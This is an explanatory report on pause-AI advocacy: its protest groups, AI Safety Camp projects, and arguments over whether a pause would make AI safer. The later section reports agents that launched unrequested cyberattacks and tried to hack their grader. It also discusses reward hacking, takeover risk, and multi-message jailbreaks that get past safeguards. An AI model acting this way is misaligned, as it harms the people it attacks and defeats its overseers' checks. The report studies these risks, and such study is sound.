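# Pause AI advocacy as a research area: projects to restrict the corporate development of advanced AI

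## What pause advocacy is and where it came from

Pause advocacy is the effort to stop or slow companies' development of more capable general-purpose AI until someone can show that it is safe and under democratic control. Advocates focus on the few companies that work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cause is most visible in protests and open letters, but it also includes a small field of research. Researchers draft treaties and statutes, look for ways to check whether companies and countries comply with them, and ask whether anyone could control very advanced AI.

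### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. At first these numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The developer gathers text, computer code and images, cuts them into small pieces called tokens, and has the network predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This process is called the training run, and it takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on sample answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results, tests it, and releases it. In May 2023, Google's Gemini model was still in its main training run, with fine-tuning and safety tests to follow before release (Google 2023).

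Developers count the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The American protest group Stop AI puts the figure for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that set off the pause debate, at about 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip when the debate began, can carry out at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, a single H100 would need almost 800 years to carry out 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would need about a month, and the chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

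That arithmetic is a large part of why advocates think a pause is feasible. Few companies can pay for such a run, and they all depend on one narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. A government that wanted to limit frontier training would therefore have few firms to watch. PauseAI, the largest of the protest networks, called a protest in Amsterdam in December 2025 to press ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Controlling hardware has two weaknesses, though. Any fixed limit on computation loosens over time because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations, as Stop AI concedes in its own proposal.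 A finished model is also a file that can be copied, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original did.

Training an AI system produces a list of numbers that nobody can read as a set of instructions. Training favours outputs that score well, and a system can score well for reasons its developers never considered. Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. If it fails in a very capable system, the result could be loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. The usual argument for taking this risk seriously is that a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards, and a capable enough system might manage to avoid it. Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is.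 Pause advocates claim that capability is growing faster than the understanding needed to control it, and their case does not require loss of control to be certain.

As of December 2026, the strongest models are far more capable than GPT-4. They operate computers with little supervision and can complete programming jobs that would take an expert a full working day or longer. They write most new code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. This brings recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, much closer than it was in 2023. Stop AI places the point of no return at the moment when AI can invent new AI better than the best human expert.

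### The letter of March 2023 and the six months after it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gave the movement its name. This open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people have since signed it. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to oversee them. The drafters also cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing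 power used for new models, and said that point had come.

*FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a narrow request. The institute did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and the pause would affect only a very small number of developers. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, because most researchers regarded total computation as a good proxy for power. That was reasonable, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's figure, so nobody outside the company could have set the limit exactly at GPT-4's level. The institute also admitted that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

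No leading company paused. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). In May, Google released a new model, PaLM 2, and announced that it was training its successor, Gemini. In September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI?* (2023) likened the supposed pause to a starting gun.

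The closest thing to compliance was a statement in April by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". But according to Gizmodo, Altman was correcting an earlier draft of the letter, which had claimed that GPT-5 was already in training. He thought this claim made the letter "sort of silly". OpenAI was between models, and outsiders could not check even that, because the institute had asked for a verifiable pause without any means of verifying one.

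The institute believed that the companies might privately welcome a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a joint public promise would relieve that pressure. That may well be right, and it would help explain why the open letter failed, since each company would have had to stop before it knew whether the others would. The episode is good evidence against relying on voluntary appeals. We can learn much less from it about a halt that governments enforce, since no government tried one.

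Opinions differ on what else the letter achieved. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a six-month pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. By September the White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish rules. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT had already drawn the attention of politicians and the public to AI, and the European Union was working on its AI law before the letter appeared. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's statement on the anniversary, that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

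Critics also objected on other grounds. The investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Others thought the signatories were exaggerating what language models could do and thereby advertising them. Meanwhile the demand had softened. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now spoke of "slowing down" AI development and put his hopes in a summit the British government was about to host.

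### PauseAI and the break with Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, organised street protests around the letter's demand. Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put a job as head of a software firm on hold, and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), PauseAI took its name from the letter, and the Future of Life Institute has become its largest single funder. PauseAI wants a pause longer than six months, in which training of the most powerful general systems would resume only where developers can guarantee safety, under an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes.

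Joseph Miller, who directs Pause AI UK, recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that two people came to the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. A year after its founding, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries at once, ahead of an AI summit in Seoul.

It also had a quarrel over methods. Two activists in the United States, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to obstruct AI companies by breaking the law openly and without violence, which PauseAI rules out. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. In 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI. That October they planned to sit down in front of OpenAI's gate in San Francisco, go to jail, and repeat this until a court held them. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency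 to prevent a greater harm.

PauseAI and Stop AI split over tactics, at least by PauseAI's account, but their difference in aims matters more for research. PauseAI wants development to stop until it can be safe, while Stop AI wants governments to shut down and destroy general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level and permanently ban new ones. Remmelt Ellen, a Stop AI organiser, argues in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that nobody can test in advance whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what people can do) would be safe, because none exists. Ellen argues that a mathematical proof is also impossible, because no model could capture how a machine that modifies itself will interact with the whole surrounding world over time. Complex machinery eventually fails, and Ellen expects the failures of a system that had taken over most human work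 to build up until they became lethal. Ellen also expects the physical conditions that suit such machinery to eventually crowd out those that people need, and puts the long-run risk of extinction above 99 per cent.

If this is right, the condition for ending a pause can never be met, and a pause that kept to that condition would be a permanent ban. But the argument's first steps show only that certainty is impossible, which is true of every technology, so the figure of 99 per cent has to come from the later steps about failure and conflict. One reader commented on the post that even among people who worry about AI, only a fringe minority believe such a number. Ellen was also sceptical of parts of the case, and wrote that the group's warning of AGI within the year made no sense.

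In November 2025, Kirchner reportedly proposed that Stop AI abandon its commitment to nonviolence, allegedly assaulted another leader of the group, and disappeared. OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police of threats. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders that year. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. The man accused had posted in the public forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

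### Who does what today

There are now enough protest groups to confuse outsiders. PauseAI is a network of national and local organisations that lobby politicians and hold lawful demonstrations. Its German branch had 15 local groups in November 2026, when about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate to ask the German government to start negotiating an international agreement, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Later that month hundreds marched with Pause AI UK in London, as Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported, two months after a surge of sign-ups there. Stop AI still favours civil disobedience, an approach that UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces to British climate groups such as Just Stop Oil. Some protesters act more or less alone. Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters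 on 2 December 2026, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

Other organisations prefer lobbying or public outreach to street protests. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, describes ControlAI as the most professional of the campaigners. ControlAI holds no demonstrations and has persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. Evitable, which the Montreal computer scientist David Krueger launched in 2025, aims to inform and organise the public.

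The policy research comes from a few small teams. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley spent most of its history on the theory of alignment, concluded that the work would not be finished in time, and now argues for an international halt. Its technical governance team studies how countries could design a halt and verify compliance. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, works on public awareness and treaty proposals. Newcomers can try this kind of work at AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme in which volunteers join a project for about three months. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, the camp has a technical track and a Stop/Pause AI track, which Ellen coordinates.

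### Ban, pause, conditional pause, slowdown

People in and around these groups use "stop", "pause", "freeze" and "ban" loosely. Their positions differ on when development should halt and what would allow it to start again.

| Position | When development halts | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | When the rule takes effect | No planned end |
| Pause | When the rule takes effect | When a stated condition is met |
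| Conditional pause | Only if a danger sign named in advance appears | As the agreement provides |
| Slowing down | It does not halt | Work continues, under speed limits or added checks |

Campaigners' labels are a poor guide to which row of the table they belong in. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. But the prohibition could end once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In the table's terms that is a pause, and a limited one, because companies could keep improving systems that fall short of superintelligence. The organisers of the *March to Stop Superintelligence* in Washington ask for a treaty that bans it, with no end stated, but they argue that anyone who builds it with today's techniques and understanding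 will kill everyone. Better understanding would weaken that argument but not Ellen's, which is that no understanding could ever be enough.

A conditional pause takes effect when there is evidence of a specified danger. For example, a treaty could require all parties to stop training once tests show that a model could escape its developers' control, and the Existential Risk Observatory has proposed an agreement along these lines. Stop the AI Race, whose supporters marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's in July 2026, makes a demand that depends on rivals' commitments rather than on danger. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) records the demand as a call for the head of every major lab to publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. This is meant to solve the problem that made the 2023 letter fail, by letting each company promise to pause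 without having to go first.

Aguirre moved to supporting a slowdown in September 2023. Slowdown measures range from licences and audits to a cap on how fast training runs may grow. "Freeze" can mean a slowdown or a full halt. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters in a nationwide walkout on 20 October wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. Supporters of either position could have joined. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners as different as National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race.

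The vagueness helps to build a coalition, but it also confuses arguments. The objection that a ban would permanently forgo AI's medical benefits does not apply to a temporary pause. Advocates make a similar mistake. Stop AI tells governments that most Americans already want AI development to stop, but its evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 72 per cent wanted development to slow down.

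## What pause projects do, and how they differ from technical alignment research

Pause advocacy includes protests and treaty campaigns, but also much smaller-scale work, much of it done by volunteers in their spare time. This work is easiest to study at AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose organisers announce each team's plans and have usually published the results. The camp also hosts a larger number of technical safety projects, so pause work and alignment work can be compared under the same rules and on similar budgets.

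### How the camp works

Someone with an idea applies to AI Safety Camp to be a project lead. The organisers offer everyone who applies on time comments and at least one call, then judge the revised plan. After they announce the accepted projects, volunteers apply to join and the leads choose their own teams. The 2026 projects ran online from 12 January to 19 April with weekly meetings, and according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* everyone had to put in ten hours a week. Over fourteen weeks, a team of five has about 700 hours, a little more than four months of one person's full-time work, which is enough for a report, a small experiment or a trial campaign.

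The projects are also cheap, averaging a little under $6,000 each in 2025. Ellen, who coordinates the pause projects, put the cost of that year's round of 32 projects at $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers and $76,000 for stipends.

Pause projects are a minority at AI Safety Camp. Ellen counted about five in 2024 and five in 2025, against roughly five times as many other projects. For 2026, the camp told donors that the number had doubled to ten, while Robert Kralisch, who coordinates the research projects, had accepted 19 of 31 proposals. But only five projects on the 2026 list openly aim to stop or pause AI, so explicit pause work may not have grown at all. The count of ten apparently includes five more projects on subjects such as consumer pressure and the psychological effects of chatbots, which the camp's page lists under a separate heading about wiser decisions on AI.

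Linda Linsefors, an organiser who has since left, explained in a discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the split into two tracks came from her and Ellen's different beliefs about AI risk and let each of them accept projects independently. Ellen thinks nobody can make AGI safe and is interested only in projects that aim to stop AI progress.

He asks that a project have a clear scope, built around an aim that would robustly help to pause or stop AI, and that it take account of other communities' concerns about AI. These communities include artists and privacy advocates who object to companies' use of personal data, workers who object to shoddy automation, and people who live near data centres. On both tracks, the camp also requires project leads to explain how success would make the world safer, show that a remote team could do the work in three months, deal with possible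 harms, and have the skills and time to finish the project. The organisers reject anything they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Pause leads do not need a research record, but they must have overseen similar work before or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who have.

Chris Leong, who has led a project there, thinks the organisers should filter more strictly, because newcomers cannot easily tell a promising project from a weak one. Linsefors replied that they already require a plausible account of each project's effect. But she also said that any project above a minimum standard gets in, and that projects have not had to compete for places. A donor can therefore infer that an accepted project is reasonable and probably harmless, but can learn little about whether it is better than the alternatives.

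### Four kinds of project

Ellen has described four kinds of pause project that he wants to support:

- Research projects look into a neglected reason for restricting AI. One example is an attempt to formalise an argument that AGI cannot be contained.
- Engineering projects demonstrate that a model is already unsafe, or define what a safe one would be for. An earlier team worked on operational design domains, a term from self-driving cars for the roads, weather and speeds that a vehicle's designers built it to handle. General-purpose chatbots have no comparable limits, and Ellen regards this as a basic failure of safety engineering.
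- Outreach projects involve continued discussion with a particular group of people, as in a campaign to send messages to members of Congress.
- Direct action projects expose a mass violation of a civil right and offer legal means to restrict the companies responsible. Ellen's example is a policy paper.

The 2025 and 2026 rounds focused heavily on outreach, and neither list of pause projects includes an engineering demonstration. This is a pity, because a working demonstration can persuade people who do not share Ellen's view of the long-term risk.

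### What the 2025 teams produced

Chris Gerrby's team set out to help PauseAI grow. The plan AI Safety Camp announced was to study how other movements had expanded quickly, examine PauseAI's existing tactics, and write an official strategy for gaining volunteers, donors and protesters within six to twelve months. AI Safety Camp published much less about the result, summarising it in one sentence that said the team "explored multiple avenues of scaling the PauseAI movement". There is no membership figure from before or after the project. Sign-ups to Pause AI UK did surge in the autumn of 2026, but nothing connects the surge with this project.

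Another plan was to supply the Stop AI campaign with video advertisements. Famous people, AI experts, nurses, teachers and construction workers would each explain in a minute or less why AI had to stop. A link would take viewers to a regular call where they could join a protest or donate. The target was a million viewers a week. The project still had no lead when the camp opened applications in late 2024, and it seems to have resulted in a smaller effort. A team made short videos and posts about AI companies' recklessness, gave presentations, and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, talking to thousands of people.

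Thousands of conversations is a lot of effort for volunteers, but the team reported nothing about what people thought or did afterwards. They could have tested which of two flyers recruited more people at almost no cost. Suppose a team has 4,000 conversations, hands out one flyer in half of them and a different flyer in the rest, and prints a separate sign-up link on each. If 20 people sign up through one link and 40 through the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The team would then know which flyer recruits more people, but not whether either had changed anyone's mind about AI.

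The only other result on the 2025 pause list is a course on legal liability. Two other plans are not on the list. One was a white paper on a global pause for training runs larger than GPT-4's, which also lacked a lead in late 2024. The other was Felix De Simone's proposal to work out how PauseAI should lobby outside the United States and how its members should talk to strangers about AI. Three of the five announced pause projects led to a published outcome, and none of those outcomes includes a measured effect on companies, politicians or the public.

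### What the 2026 teams planned

For 2026, AI Safety Camp announced several projects that would reach the public directly. Dr Waku, who already made long videos about AI safety, wanted to start a YouTube channel of short videos about loss of control. The target of 1,000 subscribers and some advertising income was low and didn't measure persuasion, but an outsider could check it. Ellen offered a writers' circle for people drafting critiques of AI companies' safety failures. An organiser from Stop AI looked for people who would educate their local communities and lead them in nonviolent resistance.

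A project lead named Finn planned to contact hundreds of people and organisations already campaigning against harms from AI, including artists, teachers and religious leaders, and unite them. Of all the projects, this one best fits Ellen's criteria. But these groups want different things. An illustrator might be satisfied if companies paid for their training data, and a company that paid could keep building larger models just as fast. A shared list of contacts would be useful, but the harder task is to find a demand that the groups share and that would also slow frontier development.

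Manuela García Toro, who had worked on the PauseAI growth project the year before, turned to the psychological risks of chatbots, AI companions and therapy apps. Her team would review academic studies and incidents, draw comparisons with how other industries reduce harm, and produce a report with two or three prototype remedies. This work could do good whatever one thinks of superintelligence, though its connection with a pause is weak. Evidence that chatbots harm users might build support for restrictions, but remedies that make the products safer could also make them easier to sell.

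Jonathan Kallay asked whether protesting for bans was the only way to restrain AI companies, and proposed giving consumers more leverage over them. The initial plan was to extend existing scorecards that grade companies on safety, giving more weight to whether a company's interests match the public's. Kallay excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc" from the project, arguing that it should reflect the values of most people.

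The remaining projects were closer to academic research. One team would model the political steps towards a treaty, another would simulate a market in permits for large training runs, and Ananthi Al Ramiah's team would run survey experiments on messages about AI.

AI Safety Camp's *MAISU 2026* announced that the 2026 teams would present their work in short talks at an online conference from 24 to 27 April. The camp published its 2025 outcomes in September of that year, but there does not seem to be a similar public list for 2026, and neither Kallay's scorecard nor García Toro's report appears to be available. This is only weak evidence that the projects failed, because a team may publish late, under its own name, or only for the group it was helping.

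Some of the benefit may come from what participants do next. Erik Leklem, a member of Al Ramiah's team, wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the camp had helped prompt a move from a national security career in the US government to full-time AI safety work. The organisers describe the camp as mainly a training programme, so they would count this as a success even if the project achieved nothing.

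It is unclear whether there will be a 2027 round of AI Safety Camp on the usual timetable. No call for 2027 projects seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and in each of the two previous years the deadline for joining a team had passed by then. Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, asked for $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000, and a single donation of $40,000 arrived early in 2026. The organisers said they wanted to start more projects on slowing AI development and to examine applicants' assumptions more rigorously.

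### The comparison with alignment research

SPAR, another research programme, has advertised both pause projects and technical alignment projects in the same 2026 list. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed to develop instructions for governments on how inspectors should monitor chip production if countries agreed to halt AI development. David Demitri Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a new method for developers to train models against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The method would aim to make a model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier words when predicting the next one, behave more consistently.

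| | Pause research | Technical alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should companies stop, and how could people bring that about and enforce it? | How can developers make a system pursue the intended goals, and how would they know? |
| Object of study | Companies, laws, supply chains and public opinion | Models and the ways developers train them |
| Methods | Legal drafting, case histories, surveys, simulations, trial campaigns | Experiments on models, analysis of their internal workings, mathematical proof |
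| Success | A government or company adopts a limit, or negotiators use a design | A method makes models safer or exposes unsafe behaviour, and still works on newer models |
| Null result | A message changes no minds, or inspectors could not detect cheating | A training method changes nothing, or a detector does no better than guessing |
| Need for access to frontier models | Usually none | Often high, though small open models will do for early tests |

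Some words, such as "verification", mean different things in pause projects and in technical alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what technical safety researchers should work on. Its chapter on developing trustworthy systems runs from specifying a system's purpose through building it to verification, which there means checking that the system works as specified. In Scher's field, verification means checking that countries and companies keep an agreement. A funder who reads that verification is a priority should ask which meaning the writer intends.

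The most practical difference concerns null results. Technical teams in the camp's 2025 round reported several. One team examined how much models rely on punctuation marks in their internal processing, and found heavy reliance in GPT-2, reliance in only one layer of a DeepSeek model, and none in Google's Gemma. Another team looked for signs that a small Gemma model plans ahead when it writes code, and found that it often improvises, even where earlier research had found planning in other models. The same team tested a hypothesis about the errors of a popular tool for reading a model's internal representations, and got inconclusive results. These findings are modest, but they give later researchers a slightly better idea of where to look.

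Pause projects have produced few testable results, and their subject matter only partly explains this. No team can rerun history with and without a protest, laws have many causes, and years may pass between a campaign and a vote. But many smaller questions can be tested. Al Ramiah's survey experiments could show that a message has no effect, and Scher's work could show that a factory could hide chips from inspectors. Such a negative result would be valuable because advocates could drop or repair a proposal before a government relied on it. The outreach teams, however, set themselves tasks that were almost certain to succeed if anyone turned up.

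Pause researchers have the advantage of not needing access to AI models. They can study export controls or draft a treaty with a library and an internet connection, whereas alignment researchers outside the AI companies often have to use small open models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, and cannot be sure that their findings hold for frontier models. Researchers inside the companies have better access and do a good part of the work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen outputs for OpenAI alone. But their employers decide what they may publish, which is one reason some pause advocates distrust the field.

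### Does safety research give companies cover?

Around the start of 2025, in an exchange with donors below AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal, Ellen worried about projects that assume making large machine learning systems safe is simple or obviously doable. If participants later promoted their methods or sold them to AI companies, he argued, the companies could use them to make dangerous systems look safe. He calls this safety-washing, and thinks it lets companies avoid accountability while they keep releasing systems without limiting what the systems are for.

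Recent evidence fits Ellen's claim that safety research serves as cover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the main developers with the help of an independent panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. OpenAI's many safety papers did not prevent this. But competition between the companies explains the retreat at least as well, and to show that the research served as cover, Ellen would need evidence that it persuaded regulators or customers to accept weaker promises.

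Ellen's argument that alignment work has helped companies commercially is stronger. Fine-tuning on human ratings, which safety researchers helped to develop, did much to turn an erratic text predictor into a chatbot that people would pay for. Ellen also points out that OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advised talented engineers to work there. Former participants in his own programme have taken posts at OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as two at Pause AI. The organisers say they consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and are seriously concerned about those at other AGI companies. Ellen told donors that such posts "would be a reason not to donate to us".

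All this is a good reason to avoid research that exaggerates its results or mainly makes products more attractive, but not to give up alignment research altogether. Most advocates want a pause to end once developers can show that their systems are safe, and someone has to work out how to show that. Ellen thinks nobody ever will, so she can accept a permanent ban, but advocates who hope for safe AI one day need alignment research to succeed.

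Linsefors took roughly this position in the same exchange. She supported all the pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the camp's website, because alignment looked unlikely to be solved in time. She also thought some people should keep trying to solve alignment while others tried to slow AI down, though she agreed with Ellen that much of the AI safety community was "way too friendly" with the leading companies. Even Ellen argued to donors that a slowdown would give alignment researchers more time, though how much they could achieve with frontier training paused is a separate question.

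Technical findings can help campaigners too. One team in the 2025 round found that attacks spread over several messages break through models' safeguards more often than attacks in a single message. A company could use that finding to improve its defences, while a campaigner could use it as evidence that companies sell products whose safeguards fail. That evidence is close to the engineering demonstration that Ellen's track has lacked.

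### Why some funders hesitate

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, the funding site where the exchange took place, made a small donation to the camp but was reluctant to give much more, partly because of the pause track. Chen disliked the polarisation that talk of stopping or pausing brings, and, if forced to choose a side, might well choose "AGI sooner would be good", but did not hold these views strongly. Ellen asked in reply whether the polarisation comes from the idea itself or from how people pursue it, and nobody in the exchange settled the question.

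Another potential donor thought stopping AI was a reasonable goal but declined to support the camp, mainly because Ellen's arguments that AGI is uncontrollable seemed to them to make no sense. Linsefors answered that Ellen had accepted no project that she herself would have rejected. Her reply is relevant to donors because they can reject Ellen's theory and still find a particular project on his track well designed.

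Other donors support the camp because of its pause track. In the matched appeal for the camp's 2026 round, two donors gave $15,000 of the first $20,000 and reserved it for pause projects. Ellen's theoretical project with the researcher Anders Sandberg, which aims to formalise AGI's uncontrollability, has received $305,000 in grants.

These sums are small, and the organisations that depend on them are fragile. AI Safety Camp set out to run its 2024 round without funds. PauseAI warned in 2026 that its money would last only until October, although its German branch was still demonstrating in November. Small budgets also give small donors unusual influence. AI Safety Camp accepts earmarked gifts from $5,000, close to the average cost of a project, so one person of moderate means can increase support for a particular kind of pause work.

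### Judging a proposed project

Five questions cover most of what a donor with $5,000 needs to ask to tell a promising proposal from a merely sympathetic one. Kallay's scorecard is a good example because its aim sounds sensible and its plan was still open when the camp announced the project.

1. **Whose decision should change, and how?** Consumers would have to see the scorecard, and enough of them would have to switch to a better company for its rivals to notice. The rivals would then have to respond by limiting their most capable models, when they could improve their grades more cheaply with a better privacy policy. That last step is the weakest. A company that sells mainly to other businesses might not notice the consumers at all.

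2. **What would it add?** The Future of Life Institute already publishes grades, and in July 2026 it failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral overall. Kallay wanted to put more weight on whether companies serve the public's interests. The team would have to turn that into indicators that two strangers would score in the same way.

3. **Can the team do it in the time?** Yes, if they keep it small. In 700 hours, five people could grade a handful of companies and test the result on a few hundred consumers.

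4. **What result would count against it?** The announced plan names none, but a test is easy to design. The team could show the scorecard to a random half of the consumers and then ask everyone which AI product they would choose. If the two halves chose alike, the scorecard would have failed at its first step.

5. **Could it do harm?** A good grade is free advertising, even for a company that is racing to build superintelligence. Ellen's worry about safety-washing applies here in full. The team could reduce the danger by refusing a top grade to any company that has not accepted an enforceable limit on its frontier training.

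Based on these answers, the scorecard would merit one small grant for a prototype and the consumer test. A public campaign should wait until the test shows that the scorecard changes people's choices.

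## Judging whether a pause would make AI safer

Even a well-run pause project is wasted effort if a pause would not make AI safer. Advocates who think it would usually give some version of this argument:

1. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system far more capable than people reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.
2. Capability is growing faster than that knowledge.
3. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it.
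4. Researchers would use the time a pause gave them to reduce the danger.

Conclusion: a pause would make AI safer.

These four premises do not quite establish that a pause would make AI safer. Even if researchers made excellent use of a pause, it could do harm if development afterwards resumed in a more dangerous way, or if less careful rivals overtook everyone else in the meantime. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the pause would add less risk than the research removed. Much of the serious disagreement is about this fifth premise.

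### Testing the premises

AI companies have supplied some of the best evidence that alignment is unsolved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. The attacks injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei has an obvious reason to emphasize a competitor's failure, but he also reported similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

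These incidents show that today's methods do not reliably keep agents within their instructions. They do not show whether the problem will grow as models become more capable, and ordinary engineering may fix much of it. Paul Christiano doubts that such fixes will be enough for long. He helped invent fine-tuning on human ratings, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano*, he argued that better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) would help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

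Amodei is more hopeful, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts and plans for advanced AI, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development. Lifland does not think anyone is only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Neither claims that a method for doing so already exists, so the first premise is well supported for now, and the disagreement is about how long a solution will take.

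The second premise compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of alignment progress, but only the first is easy to observe. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. There is no comparable measure for alignment, since a fall in reported incidents could mean that models behave better or that they have become better at hiding what they do.

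The gap between the two speeds would matter most if AI systems accelerated AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted in November, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely that is. If the stock of chips stayed fixed and AI systems only found better ways to use it, each improvement could still make the next one easier to find, and the process might deliver ten years of progress in six months before it ran out. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years and thought the evidence too weak to justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's colleagues, put it above 50 per cent. A funder can act without settling this disagreement, because even Erdil's figure would be alarming for any other technology.

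Nobody can test the third premise directly without causing the disaster it describes. The failures in Amodei's account were all recoverable, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also worries that if someone stole a dangerous model's weights, the danger would remain even after the developer switched off its own copy. These are informed guesses, but the premise requires only a real possibility of irreversible failure.

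Whether people would use the time from a pause well depends on who pauses and what work they stop. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

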